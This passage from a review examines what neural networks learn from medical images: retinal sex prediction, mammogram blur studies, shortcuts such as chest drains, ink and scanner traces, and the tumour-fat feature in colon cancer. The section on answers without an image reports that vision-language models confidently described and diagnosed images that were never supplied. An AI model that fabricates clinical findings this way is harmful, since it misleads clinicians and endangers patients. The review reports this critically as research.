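Other researchers tried to predict sex from features that a person could point out, such as the shape of the optic disc, the angles between blood vessels and the colour of the surrounding retina. A weighted sum of these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 on 111 photographs from a Japanese hospital.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, searched for further features that differ between men and women, using a network that identified sex correctly in 82.9% of UK Biobank photographs. They moved a grey square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in about 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half. They then marked the optic disc and fovea in 15,000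 photographs, but could not separate men from women by the size and position of these structures. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed that the angles between certain blood vessels differed between the sexes.

The researchers also tested a genetic explanation for how the network identifies sex. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which might create a patchwork pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it cannot depend on this pattern.

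The evidence on retinal photographs points to structures at the back of the eye. Dieck et al. also mention the idea that the network detected traces of mascara or eyelashes, but as a whimsical suggestion from colleagues, not a finding.

The team put a quiz online to find out whether people could use the vessel angles. It began with a lesson on the visible differences, followed by 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs without. The 210 people who finished it were right 54% of the time on average, slightly but significantly better than chance, and the best scored around 70%. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. Combining everyone's answers raised the accuracy to 58%, still far below the network's 82.9%.

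The named features may therefore be only part of what the network uses, as Dieck and colleagues suspect. People may also be poor at judging angles, in which case a computer could make good use of a named feature that people cannot measure accurately by eye. The quiz cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not give people the exact angles.

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether damage from diabetes looks different in men and women. The study used 2,967 photographs of affected eyes, with men and women matched for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar. A network first trained on everyday photographs predicted sex with an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to tell male from female retinas in healthy people reached 0.75. In the team's earlier work with retinal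 photographs, ophthalmologists predicted sex no better than chance.

The heat maps mostly highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. In healthy eyes, they had highlighted similar regions in both sexes. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may put women at greater risk of swelling in the macula and men at greater risk of abnormal new blood vessels.

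This remains a hypothesis. Matching the groups removes some differences between them, but not the ordinary anatomical differences between male and female eyes, which could explain the AUC even if the disease were the same in both sexes. The heat maps show only locations, and Delavari and colleagues say the specific features are still unclear. Tracking which patients later develop each complication would be a more direct test.

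### Fine detail in mammograms

Radiologists look for both microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions in a mammogram. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium so small that radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger and can have indistinct borders. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms to find out whether radiologists and networks depend on the same detail.

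Their computer treated each image as a sum of waves and weakened the short ones. If a pattern repeats $D$ times per millimetre of breast, and $D_0$ sets the amount of blur, the computer multiplies the pattern's strength by

$$M = e^{-D^2/(2D_0^2)}$$

With $D_0 = 1$, a pattern that repeats every 4 millimetres keeps 97% of its strength, one that repeats every millimetre keeps 61%, and one that repeats every half millimetre keeps 14%.

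Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams once, with each exam shown at a random one of nine levels of blur, including no blur. Reading each exam only once meant that memory of a sharper version could not influence their answers. Five copies of a network read every exam at every level. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of blur from the difficulty of each exam and the habits of each reader. They measured how well the predictions separated cancers from other cases by finding the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of cancers and the share of other cases that scored above it. For example, if 80% of cancers and 30% of other cases score above a threshold, the gap at that threshold is 0.5.

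Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications. For soft-tissue lesions, it had almost no effect on radiologists but made the networks less confident and less able to separate cancers from other cases. When the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur. A second network design gave similar results, but the study had only 30 malignant soft-tissue cases.

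To find out where the detail was, the team asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the network's performance about as much as blurring the entire image. Blurring only the marked regions did less harm. Much of the detail that affected the network was therefore in tissue the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

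The team also trained networks on blurred mammograms. For soft-tissue lesions, these networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained on sharp images. The original networks' output changed when fine detail was removed, which shows that they relied on it, but they could have learned to separate these lesions about as well without it.

This result also leaves open whether the fine detail contained information about cancer that radiologists miss. The original networks had not been trained on blurred images, and that alone could have changed their predictions. Makino and colleagues attribute most of the effect on soft-tissue lesions to this mismatch between training and testing. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, so in that case the blur had removed information that the networks needed.

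### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists can judge a mammogram better than chance after seeing it for half a second, even if it contains no visible lesion. Researchers call this first impression the gist. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which radiologists could recognise that a woman had cancer from a glimpse of her healthy breast. The radiologists also gave higher scores to normal-looking mammograms from women who later developed cancer.

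The effect is weak for these early images. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (Raat and Evans, 2023) reports AUCs between 0.54 and 0.60 in earlier studies. Another measure, $d'$, was 0.22 for early images. It compares the shares of abnormal and normal cases that a reader flags, after converting both to positions on a bell curve. At this value, a radiologist who wrongly flagged 30% of healthy women would flag about 38% of women who later developed cancer. That is far too inaccurate for diagnosis, but it means the images contained some information about future cancer.

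Raat and Evans tried to make this information easier to see. They showed 34 radiologists mammograms for half a second each, and the radiologists rated how certain they were that the woman had cancer or would soon develop it. A third of the abnormal mammograms came from women who had no visible sign of cancer yet but developed it within three years. Each radiologist saw the original images and two of four filtered versions. To make the filtered versions, the researchers removed coarse patterns, then increased the brightness and equalised the contrast.

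Removing only the coarsest patterns raised the AUC for the early images by 0.13 and did not significantly change performance on visible cancers. A stronger filter raised it by 0.11 but made subtle cancers harder to detect. Two other filters, one of intermediate strength and one stronger than both, lowered overall performance and did not help with the early images. Raat and Evans suggest that useful and distracting patterns alternate across the range of sizes. The study used only 20 early cases and between 13 and 21 radiologists per filter, so this uneven result needs replication.

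"Fine detail" also includes larger patterns here than in the study by Makino and colleagues. The mammograms were 10 degrees of visual angle high, and the mildest filter removed patterns that repeated less than once every two degrees, or fewer than five times from top to bottom. If the image covered 20 centimetres of breast, the radiologists could still see patterns up to 4 centimetres long, whereas Makino and colleagues blurred detail of 4 millimetres or less. The two studies therefore do not show that radiologists' first impressions depend on the same detail as the networks.

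Statistics can describe part of what radiologists respond to. Siviengphanom and colleagues collected ratings of 4,191 mammograms, each viewed for half a second, from 13 readers chosen for their skill at this task, and averaged the ratings for each image. They then calculated 130 measures of brightness and texture and trained a classifier on them to distinguish the quarter of images with the highest ratings from the quarter with the lowest. The AUC was 0.79 overall and 0.83 for images from women who later developed cancer but had no visible sign of it at the time.

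The classifier predicted the readers' impressions, not cancer, and leaving out the middle half of the images made this task easier. The most useful measures included the spread of brightness values, the lopsidedness of their distribution, and "cluster shade", which measures a similar lopsidedness in pairs of nearby pixels. These terms describe the image precisely, but they do not identify what in the breast tissue gave a radiologist the impression that something was wrong.

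## Cues that predict the label without being the disease

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a chest drain to let the air out, so a network can identify many of these patients by detecting the drains. Other networks have depended on surgeons' ink, a hospital's way of preparing tissue, the faults of a particular scanner or the wording of a question.

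### Shortcuts, confounders, proxies and overfitting

A chest drain meets every part of the definition of a shortcut. It predicts a pneumothorax because doctors insert drains after diagnosing the condition. It is not evidence of air around the lung, since it can stay in place after the lung has re-expanded. It also fails as a cue for patients who have not had treatment yet.

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, define shortcuts in a similar way, and their software looks for them with the criterion

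$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0$$

Here $E$ is the representation, $A$ is an attribute such as the presence of a drain, and $Y$ is the label. $I$ is zero if, among patients with the same label, the representation carries no information about the attribute. A positive value means that the representation encodes the attribute, but the model may not use it to predict the label, so the attribute is only a possible shortcut.

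Many shortcuts come from a confounder, but the two are different. If one hospital treats sicker patients and also uses an unusual scanner, the hospital is the confounder and the scanner's trace in the image is the shortcut. The drain is a shortcut without a confounder, because it results from the diagnosis.

Some cues are legitimate proxies. Radiologists diagnose an effusion from the hidden corner at the base of the lung, an effect of the fluid that appears in every hospital. Whether a proxy is legitimate also depends on the task. A drain would be a reasonable cue for counting the patients a hospital had treated for a collapsed lung, but not for finding untreated ones.

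Overfitting means a network has learned chance patterns in its training images, such as noise that happens to match the labels. Testing it on new patients from the same hospital reveals overfitting but not a shortcut, because many of the new patients have drains too.

| | Example | New patients, same hospital | Patients in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Noise that matches the training labels | Performance falls | Performance falls |
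| Shortcut | Chest drain | Performance holds | Performance falls |
| Legitimate proxy | Hidden corner at the lung base | Performance holds | Performance holds |

### What a drain does to the average

Suppose a hospital tests a network on 1,000 radiographs. Of the 500 with a pneumothorax, 450 show a drain, and of the 500 without a pneumothorax, 50 show a drain. A network that predicted pneumothorax whenever it detected a drain would be right for 900 radiographs, or 90%. But its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because it would miss all 50 untreated pneumothoraces, where a warning would help most, and raise a false alarm for all 50 patients whose drain is still in place after the air has gone.

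A real network would probably combine the drain with a sign of the disease, such as the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung. Suppose the network's measurement of that line averages 1 in patients with a pneumothorax and −1 in the others, with a variance of 1, and does not depend on whether there is a drain. The line then contributes $2x$ to the total, as the known sign did in the earlier example. A drain is nine times as common in patients with a pneumothorax, so its presence adds the logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and its absence subtracts the same amount:

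$$z = 2x \pm 2.2$$

A patient with a typical line, $x = 1$, and a drain scores 0.99. Without the drain, the same line scores 0.45, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

| Group | Radiographs | Drain only | Line only | Drain and line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with drain | 450 | 100% | 84% | 98% |
| Pneumothorax without drain | 50 | 0% | 84% | 46% |
| Drain but no pneumothorax | 50 | 0% | 84% | 46% |
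| Neither | 450 | 100% | 84% | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 84% | 93% |

Adding the drain raises the average accuracy from 84% to 93%, but the share of untreated pneumothoraces that the network detects falls from 84% to 46%. A hospital that compared the two networks only by average accuracy would choose the one that is worse for its emergency department.

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest radiographs. A radiologist recorded which of the test patients with a pneumothorax had a chest drain, and most did. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The drain may not explain the whole gap, because small pneumothoraces are harder to see and doctors often leave them untreated. Editing the drain out of an image would test more directly whether the network relies on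 it.

### Hospitals, ink and COVID-19

Hospital identity was one of the first shortcuts that researchers measured in detail. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% were positive, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% were. Networks could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the radiographs by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86. The pneumonia network reached 0.93 on new patients from these hospitals but only 0.82 on patients from a third source, in Indiana.

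The clearest early evidence that networks rely on such cues came from dermatology. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so ink can predict melanoma in clinical photographs. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues compared images of the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without purple ink. A commercial network correctly classified 84% of the harmless moles without ink but only 46% with it. The moles were the same, so the ink must have changed the network's answers. When the team cropped the images to remove the ink, the network correctly classified 97% of the harmless moles.

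In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. The positive and negative training images came from different public collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The networks responded partly to text markers and to the edges of the images, where there is no lung.

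*It's easy to fool yourself*, a workshop paper by Narayanaswamy, Geraschenko and colleagues (2019), describes similar problems in two other biomedical datasets on which models had performed well. One contained systematic errors from how researchers generated the data, and the other contained a signal unrelated to the task.

### When one biomarker stands in for another

Recent studies of cancer have found cues that are harder to classify because they are real biological features. For example, a mutation in the BRAF gene can affect how doctors treat a tumour. Laboratories detect it by molecular testing, but networks can also predict it to some extent from ordinary tissue slides. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. MSI changes how the tissue looks, so a network could learn to predict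 a BRAF mutation by recognising MSI.

Muhammad Dawood and colleagues studied this problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. According to a University of Warwick press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, they analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The models' accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested them only within a subgroup, such as tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI) or high-grade breast cancers. For certain biomarkers, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with around 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer looks, so the models improved on existing information by only about five percentage points.

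An invented example shows why performance falls within subgroups. Suppose 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 60 of these also have a BRAF mutation. Of the other 850, which are microsatellite-stable, 40 have the mutation. A network that detects only MSI flags 60 of the 100 mutated tumours and 90 of the 900 others, which gives an AUC of 0.75 for BRAF. But it gives every tumour in a subgroup the same score, so its AUC within each subgroup is 0.5.

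In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network on slides from 731 patients to predict microsatellite instability (MSI) and many mutations at once. On 645 patients from other cohorts, the AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among patients whose tumours did not have MSI, AUCs for individual mutations were only 0.60 to 0.70. The network had therefore learned something about the mutations apart from MSI, but not much. Only 39 of the tumours without MSI had a BRAF mutation, so the estimate for this gene is imprecise.

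One patient's tumour, for example, had areas rich in mucus, which are typical of MSI, but no BRAF mutation. The network gave the slide high scores for both MSI and BRAF mutation, and heat maps marked similar regions for the two predictions.

The team also trained a version of the network without the MSI labels. The AUC for BRAF fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.82 in one cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in another. Leaving out a label does not remove the corresponding cue from the images, and a network trained only on BRAF labels still predicts them better if it learns that cue.

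Gustav and colleagues call how microsatellite instability (MSI) looks in tissue "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", because the instability and the accompanying mutations shape the tissue together. In a press release, the University of Warwick calls the same kind of cue a shortcut.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on how a hospital uses the score. The link between MSI and BRAF comes from the disease, unlike the link between a drain and its label, and it held in cohorts that supplied no training data. A clinic without molecular testing could use the score to decide which samples to send away first. But a doctor who already knows that a tumour is microsatellite stable would learn little from the BRAF score, just as the drain cue stops working in the emergency department.

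### Recognising where a slide came from

Tissue slides also carry traces of the centre that prepared them. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) tested whether networks use these traces in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection with slides from many medical centres. The networks had to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

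In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on slides from two centres and tested it on images from a third, Asterand. They then added Asterand's squamous cancers to the training data, but not its adenocarcinomas, and repeated the test.

| Errors on Asterand images | No Asterand images in training | Only squamous cancers from Asterand in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma | 48 of 256 | 198 of 256 |
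| Squamous cell carcinoma | 149 of 257 | 2 of 257 |
| Total | 197 of 513 | 200 of 513 |

After training on the extra data, the network classified most of Asterand's adenocarcinomas as squamous. This is probably because every Asterand image in its training data showed squamous cancer, so it learned to treat the look of the centre's images as a sign of that cancer. The total number of errors barely changed, so average accuracy would have hidden the shift.

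Kheiri and colleagues summarise such shifts in a score called the Deceptive Signal, which is the change in the error rate for the cancer missing from the centre's training images minus the change for the cancer present in them. In this experiment the score is 0.58 − (−0.57), or 1.15, on a scale from −2 to 2. They repeated the test with three network designs, different target centres and up to five centres in total, running each version five times. The average error rate for the missing cancer rose in all 30 comparisons, by 7 to 57 percentage points.

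The score needs some caution because it also rises when a network makes fewer errors on the cancer that is present, and a network might do so for good reasons, such as having seen how real tumour features look with the centre's stain. One of the highest reported scores, 1.15 for a ResNet, also disagrees with the error rates printed beside it, which give a score of 0.37.

Some of the new errors may also have arisen because adding images of only one cancer made that cancer more common in the training data, which can make a network predict it more often for images from every centre. If so, errors on the other cancer should also have risen at the centres that supplied images of both cancers. The test sets contained only images from the target centre, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the network recognising the centre.

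The researchers did not identify the cue, but they suspect differences in staining, slide preparation and scanning. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, lists many other possible cues, including how laboratories fix the tissue, how thickly they cut it and how software compresses the image. It also describes a study that treated the glass slide shared by several tissue samples as a possible source of bias.

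### Four scanners of the same model

Scanners of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. How blood absorbs light depends on how much oxygen it carries, so the images can reveal poor circulation. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four scanners of the same model and found differences in laser energy, electronic noise and the condition of the sensors. In one scanner's images, several broken sensors produced streaks and a noise pattern appeared as rings.

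The team corrected these faults in images of patients from two of the scanners, then checked the result with a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when two things are unrelated. The dependence between image and scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while the dependence between image and disease stayed at about 0.04. Even after correction, the images were more strongly related to the scanner than to the disease.

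A network could still identify the scanner perfectly from the corrected images (AUC 1.0). It did almost as well (0.98) with a patch of tissue three millimetres wide when given images at all of the laser's wavelengths, but its AUC fell to 0.74 when given only one. This suggests that much of the remaining trace lies in how brightness changes between wavelengths, though a smaller trace was present within a single wavelength.

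The researchers then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. They varied the correlation $\varphi$ between the disease and the scanner, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. If each scanner is used for half of the patients, and half of all patients have the disease, a correlation of −0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one scanner have it and 25% on the other. The association between drains and pneumothorax in the invented example has a strength of 0.8.

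Networks trained on data with no correlation between scanner and illness performed about equally well on both scanners, whatever the correlation in the test data. A network trained at a correlation of −0.5 did well only when the test data had the same association or a stronger one. It tended to call patients ill on one scanner and healthy on the other. When every sick patient in the training data had been scanned on one machine and every healthy patient on the other, the networks' answers depended entirely on the scanner. That result follows from the design, because a network cannot learn to tell the disease from the scanner using such data. The result at −0.5 is more informative, because the network learned the shortcut even though a quarter of the patients on each scanner contradicted it.

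### Answers without an image

Vision-language models can also take a shortcut by answering from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Telling them to rely on the visual evidence, as evaluators often do, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a nonexistent chest radiograph and found no acute abnormality.

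Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. The prompts said that one image was attached, as medical software might after a failed upload. The model's answers reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal findings. In ordinary chat interfaces, the models tested detected missing images more often, but adding the same false statement removed most of that improvement.

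The models also answered many test questions correctly without images. Across six benchmarks, their accuracy without images was on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy with them. This ratio exaggerates how well they did without images, because some guesses are correct by chance. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with images and 43.8% without, a ratio of 71%. Guessing would get 20% right, so removing the images cut the model's lead over guessing from 41.5 percentage points to 23.8, which is 57% of the original lead.

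To test how well a model could answer from wording alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest radiographs from a benchmark called ReXVQA, without the radiographs. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than every large model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base model was released before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The questions and options must have contained patterns that predict the correct answer. Because the model relied on this shortcut, its score does not measure how well it would read a patient's radiograph.

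Test designers often look for such patterns by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess than when it received the same questions with no comment on the missing image. Asadi and colleagues propose that a model uses additional hidden patterns when it behaves as if an image were present. They call this an inference and did not examine the model's activations.

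The researchers also propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, this removed 77% of the questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the procedure also deletes many sound questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the rest, which is below chance. Every remaining question is one that each model got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored images and repeated its answers would score zero. The researchers accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

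Later work has turned to detecting and preventing these answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested fourteen models, one of which described the same large mass near the pituitary gland whether it was given an unrelated picture or a blank one. Withholding the 30% of answers in which the detection method had least confidence removed more than half of the remaining risk. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) changes the training objective so that models learn to refuse to answer when an image is blank or wrong.

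### Unsuspected cues and unnameable ones

Anyone who looked for the drains or the ink could see and describe them. Pathologists also have terms for the tissue changes that accompany MSI, including mucus, solid sheets of tumour cells and large numbers of immune cells. Researchers could name these cues but did not suspect that a network would use them. Once someone suspects a cue, the audit is simple in principle. The team records which test images contain it and compares the model's performance on images with and without it, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for drains.

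The traces of hospitals and scanners differ from the other cues because people may be unable to name the pattern in the image even when they know its source. Engineers could explain the streaks and rings in the photoacoustic images, but after they corrected these faults, a network still recognised the scanner from something that Bender and colleagues could not remove and had not fully described. Of the cues above, this remaining signal is the best candidate for an unnamed feature. Some patterns in the benchmark questions may also be candidates, since Asadi and colleagues argue that people cannot find all of them by reading.

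An auditor can test whether a model relies on such a pattern without being able to describe it. The lung cancer and photoacoustic experiments needed only a record of which centre or scanner had produced each image, and the benchmark test involved only leaving the image out. A hospital could therefore learn more from keeping complete records of scanners, sites and staining batches than from trying to describe every feature. But Kheiri and colleagues note that such records are often missing, unreliable or removed to protect patients' privacy. Equipment records also would not have revealed reliance on the drains, because one patient may have a drain while another on the same scanner in the same ward does not.

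## Unnamed features that proved to be disease biology

Some of the unnamed patterns that networks learn are signs of the disease itself. In the best-studied example, from colorectal cancer, a network trained only on survival gave its highest scores to patches of tissue where tumour cells lay beside fat. Another group described a closely related pattern in the same year without using a network, and pathologists have since learned to score the pattern the network found.

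### A network trained on survival

Pathologists stage a colorectal tumour by how deeply it has grown and how far it has spread. In stage II, it has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall but has not reached the lymph nodes. In stage III, it has reached them. Some stage II patients benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, but doctors find it hard to tell which ones.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a network on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, all with stage II or III cancer. One network marked the tumour on each slide. Another looked at patches about half a millimetre wide from in and around the tumour, and gave each patient a risk score. The labels recorded only how long each patient had lived or been followed, and whether the cancer had killed them. Training maximised a quantity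 called the Cox partial likelihood:

$$\prod_{i\ \text{died}} \frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j:\,T_j\ge T_i} e^{f(X_j)}}$$

Here $f(X_i)$ is the risk score of patient $i$, and $T_i$ is the time of death or last follow-up. Each factor is the model's estimate of the chance that, of all the patients still being followed at the time of a death, the one who died would be the one to die. If three patients remain and have equal scores, the factor is 0.33. If the patient who dies has a score of 1 and the other two have 0, it is 0.58. Training therefore raises the scores of patients who die early.

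The score predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.70 in 1,239 other patients from the same period and 0.69 in 738 patients from later years. Adding it to nine known variables, including age, tumour grade and depth, raised their AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second. Those nine variables explained only 18% of the variance in the score, so most of what determined it was unknown.

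### Sorting the patches into clusters

*Learning from deep learning* (Wulczyn and Liu, 2023), Google's account of the project, reports that common methods of inspecting networks gave no clear answer. The team instead grouped the patches by appearance. A separate network, trained on everyday photographs to judge whether two images look alike, turned each patch into a list of numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorted 100,000 patches into 200 clusters. It places 200 centres among the patches, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

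For each patient, the researchers calculated what percentage of the tumour patches fell into each cluster, then used a weighted sum of these percentages to predict the network's risk score. All 200 clusters together explained 73% of the variance in the score in one validation group and 80% in the other. Ten selected clusters together explained 57% and 61%. The researchers did not report a figure for the tumour-fat cluster alone.

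That cluster, number 72, still stood out for its average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Patches in which cancer had invaded small vessels, an established warning sign, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who reviewed cluster 72 saw small clumps of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to a substantial amount of fat, and the team called this the tumour adipose feature. The percentage of a patient's patches in this one cluster predicted death within five years with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, not far below the network's own.

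Cluster 72 is a category of patches, not a direction in the risk network's activations, because the clusters came from a different network. It is also unclear from the high scores which part of each patch raised them. Removing the fat from the images and recalculating the scores would test more directly whether the risk network relies on it.

Another of the ten selected clusters contained out-of-focus patches, whose average score of −0.86 was among the lowest. This cluster helped explain the risk score in the first validation group, but its contribution was not statistically significant in the second. The blurred patches mostly showed low-grade tumour, so their low scores may have been justified. But the network may also have responded to the blur, and clustering alone cannot separate the two effects.

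To test whether people could recognise the tumour-fat pattern, five members of the team studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and then sorted 200 new ones, half of them from the cluster. The two pathologists sorted 87.0% and 90.5% of the new patches correctly. The three non-pathologists scored between 90.0% and 95.5%, so recognising the pattern did not require years of training.

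### Scoring the pattern under a microscope

Recognising a small patch is easier than judging a whole tumour. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the harder task on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied the published examples of the pattern, then looked for it on the original glass slides under ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated it as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

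The pathologists agreed on the exact rating for 72% of tumours, and on whether the pattern was widespread for 90%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If each pathologist rated 20% of tumours as widespread at random, they would agree on 68%. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. In this example it is (90 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.69, which is also the value in the study. Agreement is lower on some established signs, such as cancer in small vessels, for which studies report kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 with the standard stain.

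The table compares death rates using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.87 means that, at any given time, patients with the pattern die at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it. The ratios are adjusted for cancer stage, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Tumour-fat pattern | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
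| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues say that the association depends on quantity, but the numbers look more like a threshold, with no sign of added risk until the pattern is widespread. The two middle groups are too small to rule out a gradual increase. The main planned comparison, which combined "several places" with "widespread", gave a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause and 1.86 for death from the cancer, but the interval for cancer death, 0.95 to 3.62, included 1. Only 36 patients were counted as having died of the cancer.

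Tumour cells can touch the fat around the bowel only after growing through most of its wall, so the pattern might just be another measure of depth. To check, Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours of one depth category, T3, and found that the pattern still predicted survival. In Monza, widespread contact or closeness between tumour and fat still had a hazard ratio of 1.79 for death from any cause after the team also adjusted for age, sex, grade, tumour location and other variables.

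### The same sign found without a network

In 2021, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a similar pattern from their own observations. A growing tumour usually provokes inflammation or scar-like tissue around it, but in some places at the tumour's leading edge, they saw tumour cells touching fat cells with nothing in between. They called such a place a stroma areactive invasion front area, or SARIFA. One tumour gland or a group of five tumour cells in direct contact with fat is enough for a positive result. In the group's first study, Martin and colleagues found SARIFA in about a quarter of 449 patients with colon cancer.

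Members of the Augsburg and Google groups later compared the two patterns. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) report in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* that 117 of 175 published patches from the tumour-fat cluster (67%) showed direct contact between tumour and fat. All 25 of the most typical patches showed it, and none of 125 patches from outside the cluster did. In the cluster patches without direct contact, scar tissue or inflammation often separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. Some showed inflammatory cells or nerve tissue that resembled cancer.

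The cluster therefore included both tumour cells that touched fat and tumour cells that were only near it. To find out which affects survival, the team examined 138 tumours without direct contact from The Cancer Genome Atlas. In 45 of them, tumour cells lay near fat. These patients tended to survive for slightly less time than the other 93, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Direct contact may be what affects survival, but with so few patients the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of closeness.

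A network trained separately also links contact with risk. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined scores from a network of a different design, trained on patients from southwestern Germany. In 349 patients from Düsseldorf and The Cancer Genome Atlas, tumours with direct contact had 8.4 times the odds of a high-risk rating, after adjustment for depth and spread to lymph nodes. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of how one network processes images. Contact, depth and lymph node status together explained only 30% of the variance in this network's score, so the score also depends on other things.

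### What fat might do for a tumour

Tumour cells might use fat as fuel. Reitsam and colleagues (2024) found that tumours with the tumour-fat pattern contained about 4.6 times as much RNA from the gene *FABP4* and 3.8 times as much from *CD36*. Both genes help cells take up or transport fatty acids. In ovarian cancer, contact with fat cells raises *FABP4* activity in tumour cells, and blocking the FABP4 protein has shrunk tumours in laboratory models.

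This evidence is weaker because the RNA came from pieces of tissue that mixed tumour cells with their surroundings. Fat cells make large amounts of *FABP4*, so a sample with tumour next to fat could contain more *FABP4* RNA even if the tumour cells had not changed. Contact between tumour and fat could also result from an aggressive tumour or a weak immune response, and have no effect of its own on survival.

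### Evidence from nearly 6,000 patients

In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (July 2026), Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues combined results on direct contact between tumour and fat cells. The results came from eight groups of patients in six studies, each of which had adjusted for known variables such as stage.

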